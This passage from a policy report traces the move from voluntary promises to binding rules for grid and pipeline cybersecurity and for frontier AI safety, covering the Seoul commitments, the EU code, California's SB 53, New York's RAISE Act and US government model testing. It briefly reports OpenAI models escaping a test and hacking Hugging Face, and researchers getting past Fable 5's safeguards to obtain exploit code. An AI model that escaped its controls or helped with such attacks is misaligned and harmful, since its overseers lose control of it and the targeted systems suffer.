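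### Fixed criteria replace self-identification

NERC then reviewed companies' methods and concluded that they generally failed to identify all critical assets. In February 2011 it proposed replacing those methods with 17 fixed criteria. For example, power plants that could generate at least 1,500 megawatts would count as critical, as would transmission facilities operating at 500 kilovolts or more.

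FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011) gives NERC's estimates of the effect:

| Assets classed as critical | Companies' own methods | Fixed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Control centres | 425 | 553 |
| Substations of 500 kilovolts or more | 270 | 437 |
| Share of substations of 300 kilovolts or more | 50% | 70% |

The criteria also removed some assets, mainly smaller generating units, from the lists. The power companies Hydro-Québec and NV Energy opposed the change. Hydro-Québec argued that voltage and megawatts do not show whether a facility matters to the grid. That is a fair criticism of any fixed threshold, but the companies' own judgement had produced worse results. FERC also worried that attackers could use published thresholds to identify facilities with no compulsory protection. A plant of 1,490 megawatts, for example, could fall just outside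 the rules.

Another weakness of NERC's draft was that its scale for grading violations covered a company that failed to produce a list of critical assets, but not one that left a critical asset off its list. FERC proposed to correct this, and in April 2012 it approved the new standards with changes to the scale (*Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards*, 2012).

Those standards never took effect, because NERC had a better version ready before the compliance date. FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013) approved a scheme with high, medium and low tiers. Companies must use set criteria to assign a tier to every computer system that could quickly disrupt the grid, and higher tiers have stricter rules. No such computer system is exempt, which is close to what Assante had suggested.

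Even then, the new standards set no specific protections for the low tier, and FERC ordered NERC to address this. The old rules remained in force until the 2013 version took effect, so more than four years after Assante's letter, companies' own methods still determined what the standards covered.

### Pipeline guidelines without obligations

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for pipeline security. It issued voluntary guidelines in 2011 and drew on the NIST framework when it revised them in 2018. TSA's *Pipeline Security Guidelines* (2018) states that it "does not impose requirements on any person or company".

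Federal auditors interviewed ten pipeline operators, and all of them said they had put the relevant parts of the guidelines into practice. But GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) also found that the operators of at least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems had identified no critical facilities. TSA's site reviews were voluntary and covered only facilities that operators had identified as critical, so TSA would not review any sites on those systems.

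Assante had described the same weakness in the power industry nine years earlier. TSA officials defended the empty lists by saying that these operators had enough backup capacity to manage without any one facility and that TSA had questioned them closely. But three of the ten operators told GAO that some companies might be taking advantage of unclear criteria. One criterion was whether damage to a facility could cause "mass casualties or significant health effects", but the guidelines did not say how many casualties that meant. One operator wrote clearer criteria for itself and found two more critical facilities.

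TSA also had few people to check on companies. Its pipeline security staff fell from 14 in 2013 to one in 2014, and it reviewed no company's overall security plan that year. By 2018, the staff had recovered only to six. For five years, TSA had also not tracked whether companies acted on the recommendations from its reviews.

### Binding directives after the Colonial attack

In May 2021 the criminal group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attack hit the company's business network, and Colonial shut down its pipeline as a precaution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), 5,500 miles of pipeline serving the East Coast stayed closed for a week.

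TSA already had the power to issue emergency security directives without seeking public comment first, and it issued one before the end of the month. Operators of critical pipelines had to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents and compare their defences with the cybersecurity section of the 2018 guidelines. They had 30 days to report any gaps. A second directive, in July, prescribed specific protective measures.

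TSA also decided which companies the directives covered, so an operator could no longer escape the rules by reporting that it had no critical facilities.

Oil and gas groups complained that the prescribed measures did not allow for differences in how pipelines operate and use technology, according to ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators*. For example, a fixed deadline for installing software updates may suit an office network but be hard to meet on equipment that controls a pipeline around the clock.

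TSA rewrote the second directive in July 2022 to require outcomes instead of particular measures. One required outcome is that a pipeline's control systems can keep running safely if hackers get into the company's office network. Each company proposes a plan for achieving the outcomes, and TSA must approve it.

Pipeline operators therefore regained some discretion, because they can choose how to protect their systems, subject to TSA's approval. But they have less discretion than power companies had in 2008, when power companies could choose whether most of the rules applied to them.

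### The permanent rule in 2026

The pipeline directives are temporary, so TSA has to keep renewing them, and a board of senior officials has to ratify them. The board ratified renewed versions of the two directives in June and August 2024, according to a notice by DHS (2025), the department that includes TSA.

TSA started work on a permanent rule in 2022 and published a proposal in November 2024. The rule would apply to 115 pipeline operators and 178 rail, public transport and bus operators. Most would need a cybersecurity programme approved by TSA, while bus operators would mainly have to report incidents. TSA estimated the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years, an average of about $730,000 a year per operator.

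The comment period closed in February 2025, but TSA had not issued the final rule by June 2026. The Congressional Research Service thought President Trump's instructions to reduce regulatory burdens could delay it. The temporary system continues. Designated pipeline companies must still submit their security plans for approval, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026), a summary of a notice published in January.

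### What speed cost and what earlier guidance made possible

TSA imposed its first binding pipeline rules within weeks, whereas the first compulsory cybersecurity standards for the grid came more than four years after the blackout. This was in large part because TSA could act under an existing emergency power, while FERC had to wait for Congress to pass a law and then for NERC to submit standards.

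TSA issued its pipeline directives so quickly that it had to rewrite their measures after a year. This was a minor drawback, since the rewrite was quick and companies had some binding protection in the meantime. The directives' temporary legal basis may be a bigger problem. If TSA stopped renewing them before it finished the permanent rule, pipeline operators could return to voluntary guidelines without any vote in Congress.

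The slower process for the grid did not produce better rules at first. Companies had years to comment, but the standards still let them decide which of their assets were critical. FERC saw the danger in 2008 but approved the standards anyway because it wanted some binding rules in place. Correcting the problem took far longer than TSA's rewrite, partly because FERC could not change the standards itself and had to wait for NERC to draft revisions.

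Earlier voluntary work helped in both industries. NERC could submit eight cybersecurity standards in August 2006, about a month after FERC certified it as the body that would write the binding rules. TSA could order companies to measure themselves against a document they already knew. It also had a ranking of the 100 most important pipeline systems, which probably made it easier to decide which companies to cover. More than two years before TSA had to decide which companies its first directive would bind, the 2018 audit had shown that operators' own lists of critical facilities were unreliable.

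## AI companies' safety commitments and the laws that followed

Before any law required it, AI companies promised to test their most powerful models. Sixteen companies signed commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, and 16, many of them the same ones, signed a second set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The European Union, California and New York have since turned parts of those promises into law. California makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and follow it, though the developers still decide most of its contents. Neither state's law includes the most demanding promise from Seoul, to hold back a model whose risks the company could not control.

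### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments drawn up with the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first commitment was to red-team new models, which means attacking them to find out what harm they could do. The companies would test, among other things, whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or copy itself. They would bring in independent experts and report publicly on their safety tests.

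It was unclear at first which models these promises covered. The July text, reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". On one reading, a company whose new model was the second best in the world had made no promises about it. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. In both versions, the companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

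The Seoul signatories came from more countries and included Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. CSIS puts the eventual number at 20. They promised more about testing than the White House signatories had, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would:

- publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025;
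- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them;
- assess its models against those thresholds, including before release;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the Seoul text was more precise than the White House one, but it added no legal obligation and gave no outside body the power to judge compliance.

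### How well they kept their promises

Neither set of promises carried a penalty, and governments had already found they could do little when companies broke such promises. At the summit before Seoul, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI safety institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

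In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all 16 companies that signed the commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers answered every question for every company, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

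The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for all the risks that the commitments listed.

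A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but many of them did not make models that produce either.

The study also cannot show that the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against about 45% for those that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments mostly described what the leading companies were already doing.

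Outside groups have been just as critical of how companies have kept their Seoul commitments. CSIS cites a tracker by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading companies a C or worse. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Both groups campaign for stricter AI safety, so their grades may be harsh.

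Anthropic acted consistently with the Seoul promise in April 2026, when it limited access to its Mythos model to selected organisations because the model was good at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have released the model.

### Safety frameworks and the clauses about rivals

The promises in a safety framework are conditional. For example, a company might set a threshold at the ability to give a person with little training real help in making a biological weapon, and test each new model for that ability. If a model has it, or comes close, the company must add safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and guard the model's weights more tightly.

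Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, as it says in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). Two of the industry's leaders had therefore already adopted the practice that the Seoul commitments were meant to spread to the rest of the industry.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and the Seoul text allowed this if they explained the change publicly. Several of the revisions made a company's promises depend on its competitors:

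- Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework warned that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.
- OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
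- Anthropic's February 2026 revision separated the steps it would take whatever its rivals did from those it recommended to the whole industry. It dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind.

There is a reasonable case for clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor lacks comparable ones. If criminals can already get the same dangerous help from the competitor's model, one company's restraint prevents little harm and may drive customers to the less careful firm. But the company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether its competitor's are comparable. The clauses matter most when companies are competing closely, which is when each has the strongest reason to see its rivals as careless. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would limit the harm, provided it judged both sets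 of safeguards honestly.

### The EU's duties and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models extra duties. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties normally apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the EU's AI Office can extend them to models trained with fewer.

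The act does not specify how companies should carry out their duties, so the EU had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice with input from the industry. The final text came out in July 2025. Under the code, companies should write a safety framework, set out which risks they consider acceptable and go ahead with a model only if its risks are within those limits. This is a version of the Seoul promise not to release a dangerous model, though each company still proposes its own limits.

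The code also calls for outside evaluators, unless a company's model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find qualified experts. Companies objected that the requirement went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the work on technical risks, replied that they should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, while Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. A company that has not signed must still meet the same four duties and find its own way to show that it does, which gives companies a reason to sign.

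The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

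### California's SB 53

California's first attempt was a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and imposed duties on operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

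California's SB 53 was meant to make AI developers' existing safety practices compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Legislature found in *SB 53* (2025) that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

The main duties in California's law fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's usual threshold. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models were above California's threshold in May 2026 and about 15 more were between the EU's threshold and California's. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, so the real numbers are probably higher.

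California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests against them and uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

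The law requires a company to "comply with" its own framework. If a company promises in its framework to withhold a model that crosses a threshold, and then releases the model anyway, it has broken the law. The law does not set any threshold or require companies to withhold models that cross one. A company also breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about how it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

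A company can still change the commitments in its safety framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If the framework already allows weaker safeguards when a rival's are inadequate, using that clause could count as compliance.

Some companies also wrote separate documents for the new law. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI had set out its protocols in a governance framework that used the California law's definitions. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025 and called its older policy voluntary. A company that keeps two documents may be able to loosen its better-known policy without changing the document the state can most easily enforce. But the statute defines a framework broadly enough that a court might look at both.

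### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The version it passed would have banned the release of models that posed too great a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after she and lawmakers agreed to amend it to be closer to California's law. She objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Pressure from the technology industry also contributed to the amendments, Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

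Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The two laws are so similar that both legislatures declare, in almost identical statements of intent, that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, though both shorten this to 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. The New York law also gives broad rulemaking powers to the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, so the department could add detail to the duties without a new statute. California's legislature considered letting the state's attorney general update the law's definitions but decided against it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

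### One promise in five versions

The table follows a single promise, to have a safety framework and test models against it, from the voluntary commitments to the laws.

| | Framework | Testing | If the risk is too high | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House, 2023** | Not mentioned | Red-team major new models, with independent experts | Not mentioned | None |
| **Seoul, 2024** | Publish one | Assess models against the company's own thresholds | Do not develop or deploy | None |
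| **EU law and code** | The code asks for one | The act requires evaluation; the code asks for outsiders, with exceptions | Under the code, do not proceed | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **California, 2026** | Publish one and comply with it | Describe the method and publish a summary of results | No duty beyond the company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| **New York, 2027** | Much as in California | Much as in California | Legislators removed the ban on release | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

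California's legislators added a requirement for outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York's legislators dropped a similar one. Companies in California must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they may report that they used none. Illinois kept compulsory audits in the law it passed in 2026, despite industry opposition.

New York also cut its penalties. The original bill allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

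The remaining fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue. The state can seek a separate penalty for each violation, and a public lawsuit could harm a company more than the fine. Even so, a company that expected to earn billions from a model would have little financial reason to delay it to avoid a $1 million penalty.

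### SB 53's first year

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer and published by the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It explains that the law is meant to produce evidence, because governments do not yet know enough to write good detailed rules, but waiting could leave the public exposed. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and allows officials to check their claims.

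The report treats some basic choices as still open more than a year after Newsom signed the law, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. It is unclear whether a framework with one vague sentence on each of the ten topics would be enough. The report also concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

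Its writers know the subject well but are not detached from it. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the 2025 California report and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

The gap in incident reporting became obvious in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. This is partly because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Deception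 by a model can count without any injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model can break into another company's systems without meeting any of these conditions.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, state attorney general Rob Bonta, whose office enforces the law, said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

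### Should companies write their own duties?

A law that makes existing practice compulsory is practical because legislators can pass it and companies can obey it quickly. SB 1047 would have required more than existing practice, and it never took effect. Anthropic supported SB 53 while it was before the legislature, although several business groups opposed it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. By July 2026 OpenAI was backing the California, New York and Illinois laws as the start of a national standard. Its chief global affairs officer wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) that decisions on frontier safety should not be left solely to AI companies.

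A law of this kind can also keep up with the technology. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. If California had written a specific test into law in 2025, that test might have been useless a year later. Unlike a voluntary promise, the law bars companies from quietly ignoring their published frameworks and requires those that had never published one to do so.

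The law's weakness is that companies decide how much they can be punished for. The attorney general can enforce a company's promise to delay any model that gets a specified score on a specified test, but has very little to enforce if the company promises only "appropriate" safeguards. A cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording, so the law could make frameworks vaguer than they were when nobody could enforce them.

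Power companies were similarly free to choose which of their assets were critical, and most owners of power plants listed none. An AI company cannot leave its framework empty, and outsiders can read what it publishes, but it can set a threshold so high that no model is likely to cross it soon. No California official has to approve the framework. By contrast, when the EU made banks' existing cyberattack tests compulsory, an authority still had to approve the scope and plan of each test, and the US pipeline regulator has to approve each operator's security plan.

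Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient" when companies themselves were warning that their models could help people create biological threats. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment.

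SB 53 was worth having as a first step because it created a legal duty, a place to send incident reports and a public record of what companies promise. The objection is strongest if the law is treated as a finished system, because the public cannot tell from it whether those promises are strict enough, and the hack showed that it could miss serious events.

Newsom's administration now accepts much of the criticism. In November 2026 it recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, and that independent testers check models throughout their development and use. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI may resist some of this, since Lehane argued in July that states should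 leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

These are recommendations, and most would need new legislation. But Newsom has already signed one law that sets up a framework for organisations to verify AI safety and another that creates a register of AI auditors. Starting with the auditors is sensible, given that the Pentagon set a deadline for certifying its suppliers before it had enough assessors.

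## US government testing of frontier models, 2023 to 2026

California and New York require AI companies to describe their own safety tests. The federal government tests unreleased models itself, under voluntary agreements with the companies. A 2023 executive order also required developers to report their test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The voluntary testing continued and later expanded.

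Refusing to cooperate with the government became harder for AI developers in June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request. A leading American developer would now take a serious risk by refusing, so critics who call the result a licensing system are partly right. But cooperating does not earn a company a licence, and the government can still act against a model whose safeguards it helped to test.

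### A reporting duty that lasted less than 15 months

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later used, had to tell the Commerce Department how they protected its weights and how it performed in red-team tests. The order did not give officials the right to test the model themselves or delay its release.

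The order also called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, describes both sets of duties as small compared with what the Trump administration has since put together.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made developers report every quarter. The rule was still unfinished on January 20, 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked the executive order behind it. Congress had never voted on the reporting duty, so Trump could end it without Congress.

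### Testing by agreement

The voluntary programme did not depend on Biden's order. In August 2024 the institute now called CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the institute, removed "safety" from its name in June 2025 and renegotiated the agreements to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It had little reason to abolish the agreements, because they imposed nothing on unwilling companies and officials could direct the testing towards national security and foreign competition.

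On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not say how many evaluations took place before release or whether any result had delayed a model.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If an ordinary chatbot refuses a tester's request to break into a bank's server, the tester learns that the safeguard worked but not whether the model could have broken in. Testing a version without the safeguard can show whether it could. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

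### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Trump had declined to sign an earlier draft that gave the government 90 days with a model, according to a commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The final text, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with these steps:

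1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codes, decides after consulting other officials. The decision rests on a classified benchmark of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
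3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need such models.

The order's text places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, although many summaries place them before public release. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. If a company gave the government the full 30 days and then ran a two-week preview for partners, the public would get the model 44 days after the government did.

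The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

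The order does not name CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the design of the framework and consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. Officials also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

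Under the order's best-known clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot cite that section as their authority for a licensing scheme, but the clause does not ban one, and a later clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Another clause prevents companies from suing to enforce the order. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls that followed a "stark contradiction" of the order. They did conflict with its tone, but Commerce claimed to be using a separate power, and the order did not take that power away.

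### The export controls of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to selected organisations for defensive security work.

On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a non-profit group's filing in a lawsuit over the government's secrecy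 about its AI rules.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic was defending its product, but its claim was fairly specific, naming the models and describing the task. If the claim is right, removing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model.

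Anthropic then trained a new classifier, an automated filter that detects risky requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1.

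The company also made new commitments to provide the government with earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Anthropic presented these commitments partly as a continuation of its earlier work and partly as new proposals. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government would have lifted the controls without them.

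### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China. No earlier letter had applied to every foreigner in the world.

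US export rules are difficult to apply to Fable 5 because its users never receive the model. They send questions over the internet and get answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt counts as a release under export rules. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not enough, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules. Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the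 rules do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the US as an export.

The letter had a second weakness. One of the rules it cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals and did not explain how Fable 5 would serve military intelligence.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. He wrote the piece on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he could not yet weigh the provisions it cited. The Harvard essay therefore deserves more weight on whether this letter was lawful. A legal technology company sued over the controls on June 23, but Commerce lifted them a week later.

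### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request was not an order, and Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. News reports described these companies as government-approved, but OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government.

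In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this process becoming "the long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview bad news and said the company had planned an open launch.

OpenAI's safety framework would have allowed that launch. The company had tested the model's strongest version, Sol, on the Chromium and Firefox browsers. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so it stayed below the framework's critical threshold. OpenAI also said that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. Its own caution may therefore have contributed to the decision, though Altman's comment suggests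 that the government's request mattered more.

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced that GPT-5.6 would be available to the public on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source saying the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary.

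### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. It briefed companies on August 4, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would receive the details. The order had classified the benchmark but not the framework. According to the Protect Democracy complaint, an official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

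Protect Democracy had requested the framework's text, the list of participants and the legal authority for the scheme before suing four agencies on September 1. Two weeks later, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little. In November, the White House cyber office declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

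There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. Barr's objection to publishing the Federal Reserve's stress test models applies here too, and a detailed test of hacking skills could help hackers. But neither reason justifies withholding the basic procedure, such as how long a review lasts or what happens to a model that does badly.

The secrecy causes practical problems. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not know the evaluation criteria or who the trusted partners were. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that missed the briefing has to decide whether to join a scheme it has not seen. Protect Democracy adds that courts cannot review government action they cannot identify.

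### Is this a licensing system?

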